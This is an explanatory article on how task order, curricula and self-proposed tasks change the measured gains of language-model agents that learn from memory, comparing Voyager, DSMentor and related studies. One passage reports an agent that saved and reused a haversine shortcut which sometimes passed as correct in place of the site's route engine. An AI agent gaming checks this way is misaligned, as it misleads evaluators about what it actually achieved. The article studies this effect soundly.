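# How task order and curricula change the measured capability gains of AI agents that learn from memory

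## How agents learn from a stream of tasks, and how the gain is measured

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, an AI system trained to continue text, chooses actions such as clicking a button on a web page or running code, until it finishes a task or runs out of steps. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, usually stay fixed once the agent is in use, so an ordinary agent is no better prepared for its hundredth task than for its first. Since about 2023, researchers have been building *memory-equipped agents*, which are language-model agents that store text or code from past tasks and use it on later ones while their weights remain unchanged. An agent might store a summary of what worked, a warning about what failed, or a short program for a job that may come up again. If the memory consists of reusable procedures, written as code or as instructions,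 it is a *skill library*.

Such an agent works through a *task stream*, the sequence of tasks over which it keeps its memory. A *run* is one pass through the whole stream, starting from an empty memory. Task order can make a good deal of difference for an agent with memory, but makes none beyond chance for an agent without it. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) shuffled the tasks given to web-browsing agents and saw the agents' gains vanish.

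### The loop

Designs differ in what they store and how, but most fit a cycle that Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) formalized in *Evo-Memory*. At step $t$, the agent holds a memory $M_t$ and receives a task $x_t$. It retrieves the entries that look relevant, $R_t = R(M_t, x_t)$, often the few whose wording most resembles the task. It builds a prompt $C(x_t, R_t)$ from the task and these entries, and the model $F$ produces the output $\hat{y}_t = F(C(x_t, R_t))$. The agent then receives feedback $f_t$, such as whether the task succeeded, and condenses the task, attempt and feedback into a new entry $m_t$. An update rule $U$ produces the next memory, $M_{t+1} = U(M_t, m_t)$, by appending the entry, merging it with others or removing entries to make room.

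The model $F$ has no subscript $t$ because it is the same function at every step, and only its input changes. In the notation of *MoM* (2026), the agent samples its action from a probability distribution conditioned on the task and on the context from memory, so the same weights can produce a different action when the context differs.

Feedback is less reliable than the formula implies. Wei and colleagues gave the agent a correctness signal, but outside benchmarks such a signal is often unavailable. In *Just-in-Time Memory* (2026), the model that carries out the task also judges whether it succeeded, and it stores only the attempts it judges successful. The memory can therefore include failed attempts that the model mistook for successes.

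In *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), the agent can read the shared memory but not write to it while working on a task, and it receives feedback only after the task has closed. It attempts each task only once, so a lesson from one task can help only with later tasks.

### Why order matters although the weights never change

The most direct reason is that the contents of memory depend on which earlier tasks the agent solved. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had a web agent work through test tasks one after another and store reusable routines only from attempts that an automatic evaluator judged successful. On a map website, the agent first learned a routine for finding a place by its name. When it was later asked for a place's zip code, it followed the first steps of that routine, added the remaining steps itself and stored the resulting longer routine. If the zip-code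 request had come first, the agent would have had no such routine to start from.

Memory can also lead an agent to repeat a bad shortcut. Ye and colleagues tested a method that records lessons from both successes and failures. On map tasks, when the website did not load in time, the agent used the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere, instead of the site's route engine. The estimate occasionally passed as correct, and the agent saved the shortcut to memory and reused it on later tasks. The earlier the shortcut first appeared in a run, the more often it recurred.

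The order in which records arrive can change what an agent remembers through the storage rule alone, even when there is no task to solve. In *RoutePrism*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a chat assistant's memory twice from the same records, once in the listed order and once in reverse, and kept the wording, dates, storage rule and answering model the same. One of the rules they tested grouped similar records and kept only the last to arrive in each group. Across 63 questions, the two memories built with this rule shared on average less than 6 percent of the records that either contained. In the cases where one order had lost the single record that supported the right answer, the model answered 21 percent of the questions correctly without that record, 88 percent with it restored, and 28 percent with an irrelevant record in its place. The researchers chose this blunt rule to isolate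 the effect, and the questions were about a user's past remarks, so the results establish the mechanism but provide little evidence of its usual size in agents that solve tasks.

### Fixed, shuffled and self-proposed orders

A *fixed order* is one that the evaluator sets before the run and can repeat. It is usually the *default order* in which a benchmark lists its tasks, typically by task number. Ye and colleagues point out that earlier experiments with web agents generally used the default order. A *curriculum* is an order chosen to help learning, most often from easy to hard. The default order can happen to match a curriculum if the people who wrote the benchmark put the simple tasks first.

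A *shuffled order* is a random permutation of the same set of tasks. A single shuffle can raise or lower the score by chance, so careful experimenters draw several. An *order effect* is the difference in score between two orders of the same tasks, all else equal.

In a *self-proposed curriculum*, the agent picks or invents its next task. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example, a Minecraft agent built around the language model GPT-4. The model proposes each new task after reading a description of the agent's current state and a list of the tasks it has completed and failed. This changes which tasks the agent meets as well as their order. If such an agent does better than one working through a list, the reason may be the order, or it may be that the agent found more useful tasks or avoided ones it could not do. Comparison with a no-memory baseline is also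 difficult, because an agent with an empty memory would probably have proposed different tasks. Giving all the agents the same test at the end avoids this problem, and *Voyager* tested its agent and the rival agents on the same unseen tasks in a new world.

### The memory gain

To measure what memory contributes, an evaluator needs a *no-memory baseline*: the same model with the same tools solves every task with an empty memory. The *memory gain* is the average score over the stream with memory, minus the score of that baseline:

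$$\Delta = \mathrm{Perf}(\text{model}, \text{stream}, \text{memory}) - \mathrm{Perf}(\text{model}, \text{stream}, \text{empty memory})$$

The formula follows *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which calls Δ the evolution gain. Δ is positive when the agent's experience helped it on balance and negative when the stored material hindered it, as the haversine lesson could.

The subtraction isolates the effect of memory only if nothing else differs between the two scores, and some methods break this condition. One version of ExpeL, a method that extracts lessons from successful and failed attempts, can try each task several times. *Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ExpeL with the small open model Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The baseline scored 52.9 percent and ExpeL with repeated tries scored 79.3 percent, an apparent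 gain of 26.4 points. When ExpeL was limited to a single try, like the baseline, it scored 59.3 percent and the gain fell to 6.4 points, though the extra tries may also have produced better lessons.

A second limitation is that averaging over a run counts early tasks as much as late ones, even though the agent's memory is almost empty at the start and helps little. Wang, Mao and colleagues found that their web agent's success rate on map tasks rose steeply over roughly the first 40 tasks and then leveled off. An average over a short stream therefore mostly reflects tasks from the period when the success rate is still rising.

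### The frozen-memory test

Another way to measure what an agent has learned is the *frozen-memory test*, in which the agent finishes the stream and then attempts new tasks without updating its memory. Unlike the memory gain, which measures how much the agent benefited during the stream, this test measures what it can do at the end.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Prologue*, used such a test to look for order effects. They had agents build up memory from 50 programming problems from the HumanEval collection, shuffled into five different orders, and scored each finished memory on the same held-out problems. With both standard update methods they tried, the score varied noticeably with the order. In a related experiment, they saved the memory at five points along a stream and tested each copy. Performance often rose in the early or middle stages and then stalled or fell,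 so the finished memory is not always the agent's best.

The evaluator can also give a frozen memory to a different model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) does this and compares each model's score using the transferred memory with the same model's score without memory. Otherwise, a stronger model would appear to have the better memory.

### An invented example

The following example is invented, and its numbers come from no experiment. An agent faces three tasks, each of them once.

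- It solves A with probability 0.9.
- It solves B with probability 0.2, or 0.8 if its memory holds the skill from A.
- It solves C with probability 0.05, or 0.7 if its memory holds the skill from B.

A skill enters the memory only when the agent solves the task in question.

In the order A-B-C, the agent has a 0.9 chance of solving A and so having A's skill when it reaches B. Its chance of solving B is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. By the same reasoning, its chance of solving C is 0.74 × 0.7 + 0.26 × 0.05 = 0.53. The expected number of successes is 0.9 + 0.74 + 0.53 = 2.17 out of three.

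In the order C-B-A, the agent attempts every task before learning the skill that would have helped with it. The expected number of successes is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.15, the same as the no-memory baseline. The table gives all six orders. Its last column is a frozen-memory test on three new tasks, one resembling each of A, B and C, assuming each new task has the same chances of success as the one it resembles.

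| Order (invented example) | Expected successes in the stream | Memory gain per task | Expected successes on three new tasks, memory frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 2.17 | 0.34 | 2.17 |
| A-C-B | 1.69 | 0.18 | 2.17 |
| C-A-B | 1.69 | 0.18 | 2.17 |
| B-A-C | 1.28 | 0.04 | 1.82 |
| B-C-A | 1.28 | 0.04 | 1.82 |
| C-B-A | 1.15 | 0.00 | 1.82 |

The mean of the six stream scores is 1.54. An evaluator who shuffled the tasks many times would get an average close to that, but one who shuffled them once could get a score as low as 1.15 or as high as 2.17. The model, the tasks and the rule for storing skills are the same in every row.

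Luck within a single order matters too. An agent that happens to solve A at the start of A-B-C can expect 2.37 successes in total, compared with 0.38 if it fails. Solving A accounts for one success of that difference, and the rest comes from the effect of A's skill on B and C. Real experiments therefore have to separate order from chance. For ALFWorld, *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.8 for the order of the stream and 1.1 for the randomness of the model's output. An order effect of a point or two, seen in one run of each order, would be very weak evidence that order matters.

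An agent that has just finished C-B-A has a memory gain of zero, but nine times in ten it has solved A at the end and stored the skill. It will therefore succeed on a new task like B with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, compared with 0.2 for a fresh agent. The frozen-memory test measures this learning, which does not show up in the stream score. The test does not remove the order effect entirely, as the last column shows, because an agent that meets B before A usually fails B and never sees it again. An agent that set its own tasks could return to B after learning A, which none of the six permutations allows.

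The two measures can also differ in the opposite direction, when an agent gains over the stream but not on held-out tasks. Dong and colleagues ran Agent Workflow Memory with Qwen3-8B on APIBench, a test of choosing the right software interface for a request. Over the stream, the agent scored 73.9 percent against a baseline of 64.5, a memory gain of 9.4 points. On held-out tasks, using its memory from the end of the stream, it scored 65.0 against 67.8. That shortfall of 2.8 points is small and may be noise. A more elaborate method, G-Memory, gained 16.3 points over the same stream but scored 67.5 on the held-out tasks, about level with the baseline.

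Evaluators usually test a fresh agent, as Yan and colleagues observe of agent benchmarks in general, but an agent in use may carry the memory of everything it has done so far. This is a problem for inability arguments, which hold that a system is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. Such an argument could rely on the fresh agent's success probability of 0.2 when the agent in use succeeds with probability 0.74.

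## Voyager: an agent that sets its own tasks in Minecraft

The claim that a good choice of tasks makes a large difference to agents with memory starts with Voyager, a Minecraft agent built around GPT-4. Minecraft has no fixed goal, and players gather materials and turn them into tools. Wang and colleagues reported that the agent obtained 93 percent fewer kinds of item when random tasks replaced the ones it proposed for itself. Voyager's scores are now mainly of historical interest, since newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4. The 93 percent figure still deserves a close look because the experiment changed several things besides the order of the tasks.

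### How Voyager picks a task and stores a skill

One of GPT-4's three roles in Voyager is to write the curriculum, one task at a time. It receives the agent's inventory, equipment, location and health, the nearby blocks and creatures, and lists of completed and failed tasks. It also receives some questions and answers about the game written by GPT-3.5, a cheaper model. The prompt gives the overall goal as discovering "as many diverse things as possible" and instructs GPT-4 not to make the next task too hard. GPT-4 responds with one short instruction, such as to craft a stone pickaxe.

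Wang and colleagues also set part of the progression by hand. At the start of a run, the prompt lists only a few basic items along with the agent's equipment, its position and the nearby blocks. The prompt adds the full inventory after the agent has completed seven tasks, and health, hunger and the time of day after fifteen. They designed this schedule so that the agent would begin with basic skills, so the curriculum's tendency to put easy tasks first does not come entirely from GPT-4.

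As the programmer, GPT-4 writes code for the task, and the game runs it. As the critic, GPT-4 judges from the agent's new state whether the task is complete. If it is not, the critique and any error messages go into the prompt for another round of coding. If the program succeeds, Voyager stores it in the skill library, indexed by a numerical encoding of a short description. After four failed rounds, Voyager adds the task to a list of failed tasks and GPT-4 proposes another. GPT-4 may propose the failed task again later, whereas an agent that works through a fixed list once cannot retry a task it failed.

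For each new task, the agent retrieves the five stored programs whose descriptions fit best, and GPT-4 can call them from new code. One stored program, for example, smelts five pieces of raw iron. If the agent has no furnace, the program calls another program that crafts one.

### With and without the skill library

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, for 160 prompting iterations each time. It obtained 63, 58 and 67 different items, an average of about 63. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that splits a goal into subgoals, obtained 11, 22 and 25. AutoGPT has no self-proposed curriculum, no skill library and no critic, so this gap does not measure how much any one of them contributes.

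A version of Voyager without its library is more informative. The table gives the average number of iterations to success, with the number of successful attempts out of three in brackets. The first four rows come from the exploration runs. For the last four, the agent started in a new world with an empty inventory and had up to 50 iterations to complete a task it had not seen before.

| Goal | With skill library | Without skill library |
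|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 (3) | 7 (3) |
| Stone tool | 11 (3) | 9 (3) |
| Iron tool | 21 (3) | 29 (3) |
| Diamond tool | 102 (1) | none (0) |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 19 (3) | 36 (2) |
| New world: golden sword | 18 (3) | 30 (3) |
| New world: lava bucket | 21 (3) | 27 (3) |
| New world: compass | 18 (3) | 26 (3) |

Both versions kept the self-proposed curriculum while exploring, and they advanced at about the same speed up to iron tools. The difference at the iron level, 21 iterations against 29, is within the spread of the runs, and the diamond result is based on a single success. The library helped more later. Without it, the count of new items tended to level off toward the end of a run, and the agent needed more iterations for every task in the new world. AutoGPT failed all twelve of its attempts in the new world without Voyager's library and succeeded in four of twelve with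 it.

These reported tests show that a filled library helps, but every library in them came from the self-proposed curriculum. None came from random tasks or a list written by hand, so the tests don't show how task order affects a finished library's usefulness.

### What the 93 percent drop measures

For the random condition, Wang and colleagues collected 101 items that Voyager had obtained and drew one at random whenever the agent needed a new task. A 93 percent drop from 63 items leaves between four and five. Reflexion, an agent with neither a skill library nor a curriculum, did about as well in their tests, ending each run with five. They attribute the drop to some tasks being too hard when the agent attempts them out of order.

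This is surely part of it. Minecraft has hard prerequisites: a player needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. But a random draw also omits tasks, and a rough calculation shows how much that could matter. If every task fails and uses all four rounds, 160 iterations allow about 40 tasks. Take four items that build on one another, a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe, an iron pickaxe and a diamond, and suppose the agent draws 40 different items from a pool of 101 that contains all four. The chance that all four come up, and in the right order, is

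$$\frac{40\cdot 39\cdot 38\cdot 37}{101\cdot 100\cdot 99\cdot 98}\times\frac{1}{4!}\approx 0.022\times 0.042\approx 0.0009.$$

The factor of 0.042, or 1 in 24, comes from random order. The factor of 0.022 comes from leaving out tasks that the chain needs, and it would remain even if the agent sorted its 40 tasks perfectly. The calculation is too pessimistic, because a program can make a missing tool along the way, as the smelting program does with the furnace. Still, it shows why the 93 percent is not strictly an order effect, which would require the same tasks in both conditions.

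The random draw also ignores the agent's location. One Voyager run crossed a desert and a bamboo jungle and collected cactus and bamboo, while another crossed snowy plains and found neither. A random draw can assign cactus to an agent in a snowfield, whereas GPT-4 receives a list of nearby blocks and can choose something within reach. GPT-4 also makes mistakes, and occasionally proposed a copper sword, which does not exist in the game. An experiment on order alone would record the tasks GPT-4 proposed in one run and give them to fresh agents in the same world, some in the recorded order and some shuffled.

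It is unclear how much of the 93 percent drop comes from memory. When a benchmark resets its environment before each task, an earlier task can affect a later one only through what the agent has stored. Voyager's world does not reset. A pickaxe made for one task is still in the inventory for the next, so even an agent with no skill library would do better to make the pickaxe first. This effect seems to matter a good deal, because the version without a library reached iron tools in all three runs in the table. Measuring memory's share of the drop would require a fourth condition, random tasks without a library, but the researchers removed only one component at a time.

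The handwritten curriculum raises a different problem, because it aims at a diamond while the score counts distinct items. Its ten steps are to mine three logs, craft a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine eleven cobblestones, craft a stone pickaxe and a furnace, mine and smelt three pieces of iron ore, craft an iron pickaxe, and mine a diamond. Wang and colleagues report that it, too, fell short of the self-proposed curriculum, and they blame its failure to take the agent's live situation into account. But an agent that completed all ten steps would hold only about a dozen kinds of item, plus fuel and whatever it picked up on the way, whereas GPT-4 was prompted to seek variety, which raises the score. A fairer comparison would have measured how often each curriculum led to a diamond. The self-proposed curriculum has no great lead on that measure, since only one Voyager run in three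 made a diamond tool.

It is also doubtful how far the result carries over to environments the model does not already know. *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of how language-model agents discover tools, breaks a discovery into the chances of coming across something, recognizing its use, and then carrying out the task. For Voyager, the recognition step is trivial because GPT-4 had already learned from its training text that, for instance, zombies drop rotten flesh. GPT-4 presumably also learned there that stone comes before iron. In an unfamiliar environment, a model would have to find out which tasks are easy before it could put them first.

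Even within Minecraft, changing the model behind an agent that sets its own tasks changes both which tasks it attempts and how well it does them. In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) replaced GPT-4 with the later GPT-4o and made only the necessary prompt changes. The agent took 11 iterations to make a wooden pickaxe and 19 to make a stone one, compared with 6 and 11 in the original results. Only two of three runs produced an iron pickaxe within the 30-iteration limit. The slowdown may be due to prompts written for the older model, and three runs are a small sample.

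### Later agents that propose their own practice

Voyager explores and learns in a single run, but several later agents first practise on tasks they set themselves, then take the resulting library or notes to the tasks they are scored on. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) does this for websites. GPT-4o looks at a page, proposes a short skill that the library lacks, and practises it. If a judge model accepts the attempt, the agent turns it into a Python function, which it then tests and debugs. The prompts steer the proposals from simple skills toward combinations of skills, and after enough practice the agent began to write functions that call several earlier ones.

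After 160 iterations of practice on each site, the agent's success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five simulated websites, rose from 22.6 to 29.8 percent. The weaker GPT-4o-mini improved from 9.2 to 14.1 percent when it used the functions that GPT-4o had written. Zheng and colleagues compared the practised agent with one that had no skills, with agents from other research groups, and with one that used functions written by people. These comparisons measure how much the practice helped, but not whether 160 tasks from a list, or the same 160 in another order, would have helped less.

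Other work trains models on tasks they propose themselves. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had a model write tasks and code to check the solutions, then trained the model on those tasks by reinforcement learning. This more than doubled the performance of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on two tests of tool use. Because this training changes the model's weights, the result has little bearing on what an agent can accumulate in a memory.

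Researchers now use Voyager mostly as a baseline. *OpenKAGE* (2026), which studies groups of Minecraft agents that share knowledge, rebuilds it on the recent model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and runs each method ten times, compared with three in the original. Its control condition removes memory, reflection and the skill library together, so the comparison measures their combined effect and does not isolate the effect of task choice. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) compares agents that learn skills as programs, and includes Voyager only on Crafter, a survival game whose overall aim is the same in every episode. On its other benchmarks the evaluator sets a new goal each time, so a curriculum that the agent writes for itself would have to keep up with a changing goal. This incompatibility is probably one reason researchers so seldom test self-proposed tasks against given ones.

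### Self-proposed tasks against given and random ones

Such comparisons are rare, and the two that come closest for agents with fixed weights both date from 2026. In both, the agent practises first and is then tested with its memory frozen, so the order of the test tasks does not affect the final score.

*PREPING* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among a proposer, a solver and a validator. The proposer keeps a record of the tasks and tools it has tried and the facts it has learned about the environment, and uses it to invent new tasks. The solver attempts these tasks. The validator rejects those that the environment does not support, and only attempts at the remaining tasks can add to the solver's memory.

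Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Daedalus*, put more weight on difficulty. The agent that writes the tasks makes a task harder if the solver never fails it, or easier if the solver fails it eight times, and then tries again. When the solver fails but can still recover, another model writes advice based on the failure, and the advice enters the memory only after the solver has succeeded three times in a row with it. Practice therefore stays near the limit of what the solver can do, rather than following a fixed path from easy to hard.

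The table shows success rates in percent on three benchmarks. In AppWorld, the agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. The τ²-bench figures cover the retail part of that customer-service test, and the AutomationBench figures cover the operations part of that business-workflow test. The two studies used different models, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Test and study | No memory | Exploration without tasks | Self-proposed tasks | Given training tasks |
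|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Choi and colleagues | 69.6 | 74.6 | 83.7 | 82.7 |
| AppWorld, Edy and colleagues | 44.3 | 38.7 | 60.2 | 60.8 |
| τ²-bench retail, Edy and colleagues | 57.5 | not reported | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| AutomationBench, Edy and colleagues | 31.7 | not reported | 36.0 | 40.0 |

Self-proposed tasks did about as well as given ones, a respectable result because the given tasks came from the same benchmarks as the test. The comparison in *Daedalus*, by Edy and colleagues, is better controlled than the one in *PREPING*. Both conditions in *Daedalus* used the same method of turning failures into tested advice, and the number of practice sessions matched the number of training tasks. In *PREPING*, the agent with given tasks used a different memory system, without the validator. Neither study suggests that an agent learns much more by choosing its own tasks. In *Daedalus*, the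 given tasks did slightly better on all three tests, by margins that could be noise. The researchers built only one memory per method and repeated only the final test, so their error bars don't include variation from repeating the practice with other tasks or in another order.

Choosing practice tasks carefully seems to matter less than filtering what the agent remembers from them. When Choi and colleagues removed both the proposer's record and the validator, the agent scored 47.8 percent on AppWorld, below the 69.6 percent it scored with no memory. Restoring the validator, which filters the memory, added about 30 points and brought the score to 78.2 percent. Restoring the record as well, which improves the proposals, added another 5.5 points and brought it to 83.7 percent. On BFCL v3, a test of calling software functions correctly, the same two steps added 2.5 and 3.2 points. In *Daedalus*,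 giving the proposing agent a survey of the environment and guidelines from earlier sessions cut the cost of practice by 48 percent but raised the score only from 59.0 to 60.2.

These differences are very small compared with Voyager's 93 percent, probably in large part because the environments differ. *Daedalus* resets the environment before every attempt, so no task has to supply a tool for the next. The unguided condition in *PREPING* was also not random in Voyager's sense, because a language model still invented the tasks and could avoid absurd ones. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has a random condition closer to Voyager's, although its agent's weights do change. It trained the agent on a presentation program for three rounds. After the last round, the agent scored 40.7 when feedback from the previous round shaped the new tasks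 and 36.4 when the new tasks were random. The two conditions again differed in which tasks the agent met, so the 4.3-point difference reflects the combined effect of the choice of tasks and their order.

Practice of this kind affects how well an agent performs at the start of a task stream. Choi and colleagues split AppWorld's test tasks into 18 shuffled streams of 30. An agent that began with an empty memory and learned as it went solved 74.4 percent of the first ten tasks. An agent with a memory built during practice and then frozen solved 79.4 percent, and one that had practised and kept learning solved 82.2 percent.

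More practice can also lower the score. Edy and colleagues extended one AppWorld practice run to 140 sessions and tested the memory at intervals. The first five sessions produced more than half of the eventual gain. The score peaked at 90 sessions, then fell as the memory kept growing. They traced the drop to the step that merges the advice into one document, which began to misstate when some of the advice applied. A different merging method, designed for larger collections, scored 54.6 percent, compared with 53.7 percent for the original method, but this was still well below the peak.

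## DSMentor: sorting data-science problems from easy to hard

*DSMentor* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of task order alone, using data-science problems that an agent solves by writing a short program to analyze a table of data. The agent worked through the same problems from easy to hard, from hard to easy, and in random order. Putting easy problems first helped on some problem sets, but the agent still got most of its gain from memory when the problems came in random order.

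### How DSMentor works

DSMentor uses one language model in two roles. As the Mentor, the model reads each problem's description before work begins and assigns a difficulty level, following written guidelines. It isn't given the reference solutions or anyone's results, since these are often unavailable in practice. In one example, it rated finding the big countries in a table as easier than finding the "largest single number", because the first takes only a filter and the second requires counting how often each number occurs. DSMentor then sorts the problems from easy to hard.

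As the Student, the model works through the sorted list. When it reaches problem $i$, its memory is

$$M_i = \{(p_1, c_1, t_1),\ (p_2, c_2, t_2),\ \dots,\ (p_{i-1}, c_{i-1}, t_{i-1})\}.$$

Each memory entry holds an earlier problem's description $p$, the code $c$ that the Student wrote for it, and a tag $t$, "correct" or "incorrect". The Student retrieves the entries whose descriptions are most similar to the new problem and reads them in order of increasing similarity. It then writes a program, the benchmark checks the output, and the attempt goes into memory with its tag.

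Because failures stay in memory, the Student has exactly $i-1$ entries when it reaches problem $i$ in any order. The order determines which problems those entries cover and how many of them the Student solved. Starting with easy problems gives the Student the most entries when it reaches the hardest ones, while starting with hard problems gives it the most entries for problems it could probably have solved without help.

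When Wang and colleagues removed the failures from the memory of a Student based on the open model Llama 3.1 70B, its score fell on all five problem sets, by 0.7 to 5.9 points. They suggest that failures matter less in large sets, where the Student can find enough correct examples. This doesn't fit all their results, because the score fell more on QRData, a set of 411 statistical and causal problems (3.3 points), than on a set of 187 problems (2.7 points).

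### Separating the effect of order from the effect of memory

The order comparison used DSEval, a benchmark that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Benchmarking Data Science Agents*. It has four sets: LeetCode (40 problems), StackOverflow (202), Exercise (187) and Kaggle (396). Wang and colleagues ran each sorted order three times and the random order five times, and averaged the results. They also tested the same models with the same instructions but no memory, which makes it possible to split the gain in two:

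$$P_{\text{easy first}} - P_{\text{no memory}} = (P_{\text{random}} - P_{\text{no memory}}) + (P_{\text{easy first}} - P_{\text{random}}).$$

The first bracket is the memory gain with problems in random order, and the second is the order effect, the extra gain from sorting them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and both parts of the gain in percentage points.

| Set and model | No memory | Random | Easy first | Hard first | Memory gain in random order | Extra gain from easy first |
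|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0 | 85.0 | 89.2 | 83.3 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| LeetCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 72.5 | 77.0 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| StackOverflow, Claude | 80.4 | 80.0 | 83.7 | 79.7 | −0.4 | 3.7 |
| StackOverflow, Llama | 73.9 | 80.3 | 83.7 | 80.7 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Exercise, Claude | 74.5 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 74.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Exercise, Llama | 74.7 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
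| Kaggle, Claude | 64.1 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 68.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Kaggle, Llama | 53.9 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 58.3 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

On StackOverflow, memory helped Claude when problems were sorted from easy to hard, but not when they came in random order or hardest first. An evaluator who tried only those last two orders would have concluded that memory was useless. On Kaggle, Claude gained almost four points from memory in every order. The problem set alone doesn't determine how much of the gain depends on order, though, since Llama got about two thirds of its StackOverflow gain without sorting.

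Averaged across the sets, weighted by number of problems, memory added 2.6 points for Claude and 3.4 for Llama with the problems in random order. Sorting them from easy to hard added another 1.2 points for Claude and 1.3 for Llama.

The order effect was 2.2 to 4.2 points on LeetCode and StackOverflow, where each problem stands alone, but at most 0.6 on Exercise and Kaggle. Exercise and Kaggle consist of 21 and 31 sequences, respectively, in which a later problem may use a variable from an earlier one or make sense only after it. Zhang and colleagues found that the chains of dependent problems averaged about four problems and reached ten. The effect may have been small because the Mentor kept each sequence together, though this is a guess. It would then have had only 31 blocks to rearrange in Kaggle, and most problems would have followed the ones most closely related to them in any order.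 DSEval can restore the correct variables before each problem, so an evaluator could test this explanation by reordering problems within the sequences.

### How well the results support easy-first

Wang and colleagues conclude that both models do better in either sorted order than in a random one. Their scores support this for easy-first, which beat random in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other, but not consistently for hard-first. Hard-first scored below random on three of the four sets with Claude and above random on three of the four with Llama. In other work, hard-first has come out ahead, as it did for the strongest agent that Wei and colleagues tested.

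Some of the larger gains reported for DSMentor have little to do with order. DSMentor with Claude beat the best rival agent by 8.8 points on Exercise and 8.3 on Kaggle, but it beat Claude without memory by only 3.6 and 3.7. On the causal problems in QRData, the reported gain of 8.8 points is over GPT-4 without memory, while the gain over Claude without memory is 7.7.

The LeetCode result is fragile because the set has only 40 problems, so each is worth 2.5 points. Claude solved only 1.7 more problems on average with easy ones first (35.7) than in a random order (34). In another test, the researchers kept the easy-first task order but arranged the retrieved examples in the prompt by difficulty instead of similarity. Claude's score fell to 85.0, the same as in a random order. Either the arrangement of examples within a prompt matters as much as the order of the tasks, or a difference of four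 points on this set can easily arise by chance. The same change lowered Claude's score by only 0.2 points on StackOverflow, where the effect of task order looks more reliable.

Repeating a sorted order three times does not show how much scores vary between orders, because each repeat uses the same or nearly the same sequence. Wang and colleagues also set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from the models' output. The five runs in random order would be more informative, but the published tables give only their average. Even if easy-first order beat all five shuffles on some problem set, an arbitrary sixth order would do the same one time in six if difficulty were irrelevant. Agreement across problem sets and models is therefore better evidence than any single row of the table, although the two models' results are not independent because both worked on the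 same problems.

The number of retrieved examples may also have biased the comparison. It varied by model and problem set, and on StackOverflow it was 15 for Llama and 5 for Claude. If the researchers chose the numbers that worked best with easy problems first, the other orders were at a disadvantage.

All of these scores come from the task stream itself. Without a test that freezes the agent's memory, they don't show whether easy-first ordering leaves the agent any more capable at the end.

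### Ways of rating difficulty

A curriculum requires a measure of difficulty, and Wang and colleagues tried several. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when each measure set the easy-first order, with random order and no memory for comparison.

| Source of the difficulty rating | LeetCode, Llama | LeetCode, Claude | StackOverflow, Llama | StackOverflow, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
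| Problem text, rated by the Mentor | 79.2 | 89.2 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Pass rate of Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0 | 88.3 | 82.5 | 82.7 |
| Pass rate of Claude 3 Haiku | 77.5 | 86.7 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Reference code | 75.0 | 82.5 | 81.2 | 83.2 |
| Human labels | 74.2 | 89.2 | not tested | not tested |
| *Random order* | 77.0 | 85.0 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| *No memory* | 72.5 | 80.0 | 73.9 | 80.4 |

DSMentor compares these ratings with a baseline "without curriculum" that also has no memory, so the measured gain includes the effect of memory. Random order is the fairer comparison. On StackOverflow, sorting by any of the four ratings beat random order with both models, by 0.9 to 3.7 points. This is probably the study's best evidence that putting easy problems first helps, because the ratings are based on different information. On LeetCode, three of the ten sorted orders did worse than random order.

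The Mentor's judgment of difficulty from the text did best or tied for best in three of the four columns. This is somewhat surprising, because language models can be poor judges of difficulty. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, asked GPT-4o to label 1,825 LeetCode problems as easy, medium or hard. It matched the site's label 37.75 percent of the time and called 321 of the 385 hard problems easy. A conventional classifier reached 86 percent, but it also had each problem's input-size limits and the share of submissions that were correct. The researchers had removed such numbers from the text they gave GPT-4o. By contrast, a version of GPT-5 rated the questions in *QuantumBench* (2025), a test of quantum science, as harder than human experts did.

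GPT-4o's labels put most of the hard problems in the same class as the easy ones, which makes them hard to sort. A uniform bias would do no harm, because sorting needs only the ranking. A finer scale can work much better. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), the open model Qwen 2.5 72B received 20 planning problems labeled with the length of their shortest solution, then scored new problems from 0 to 100. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the true lengths, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. When the model compared problems two at a time, the correlation was only 0.52. The Mentor had guidelines but no labeled examples, so its rankings may be less accurate than those from Qwen's scores.

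Sometimes the difficulty isn't in the text at all. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted which programming tasks an agent would solve. They used a standard model from educational testing, in which an agent of ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\beta$ with probability

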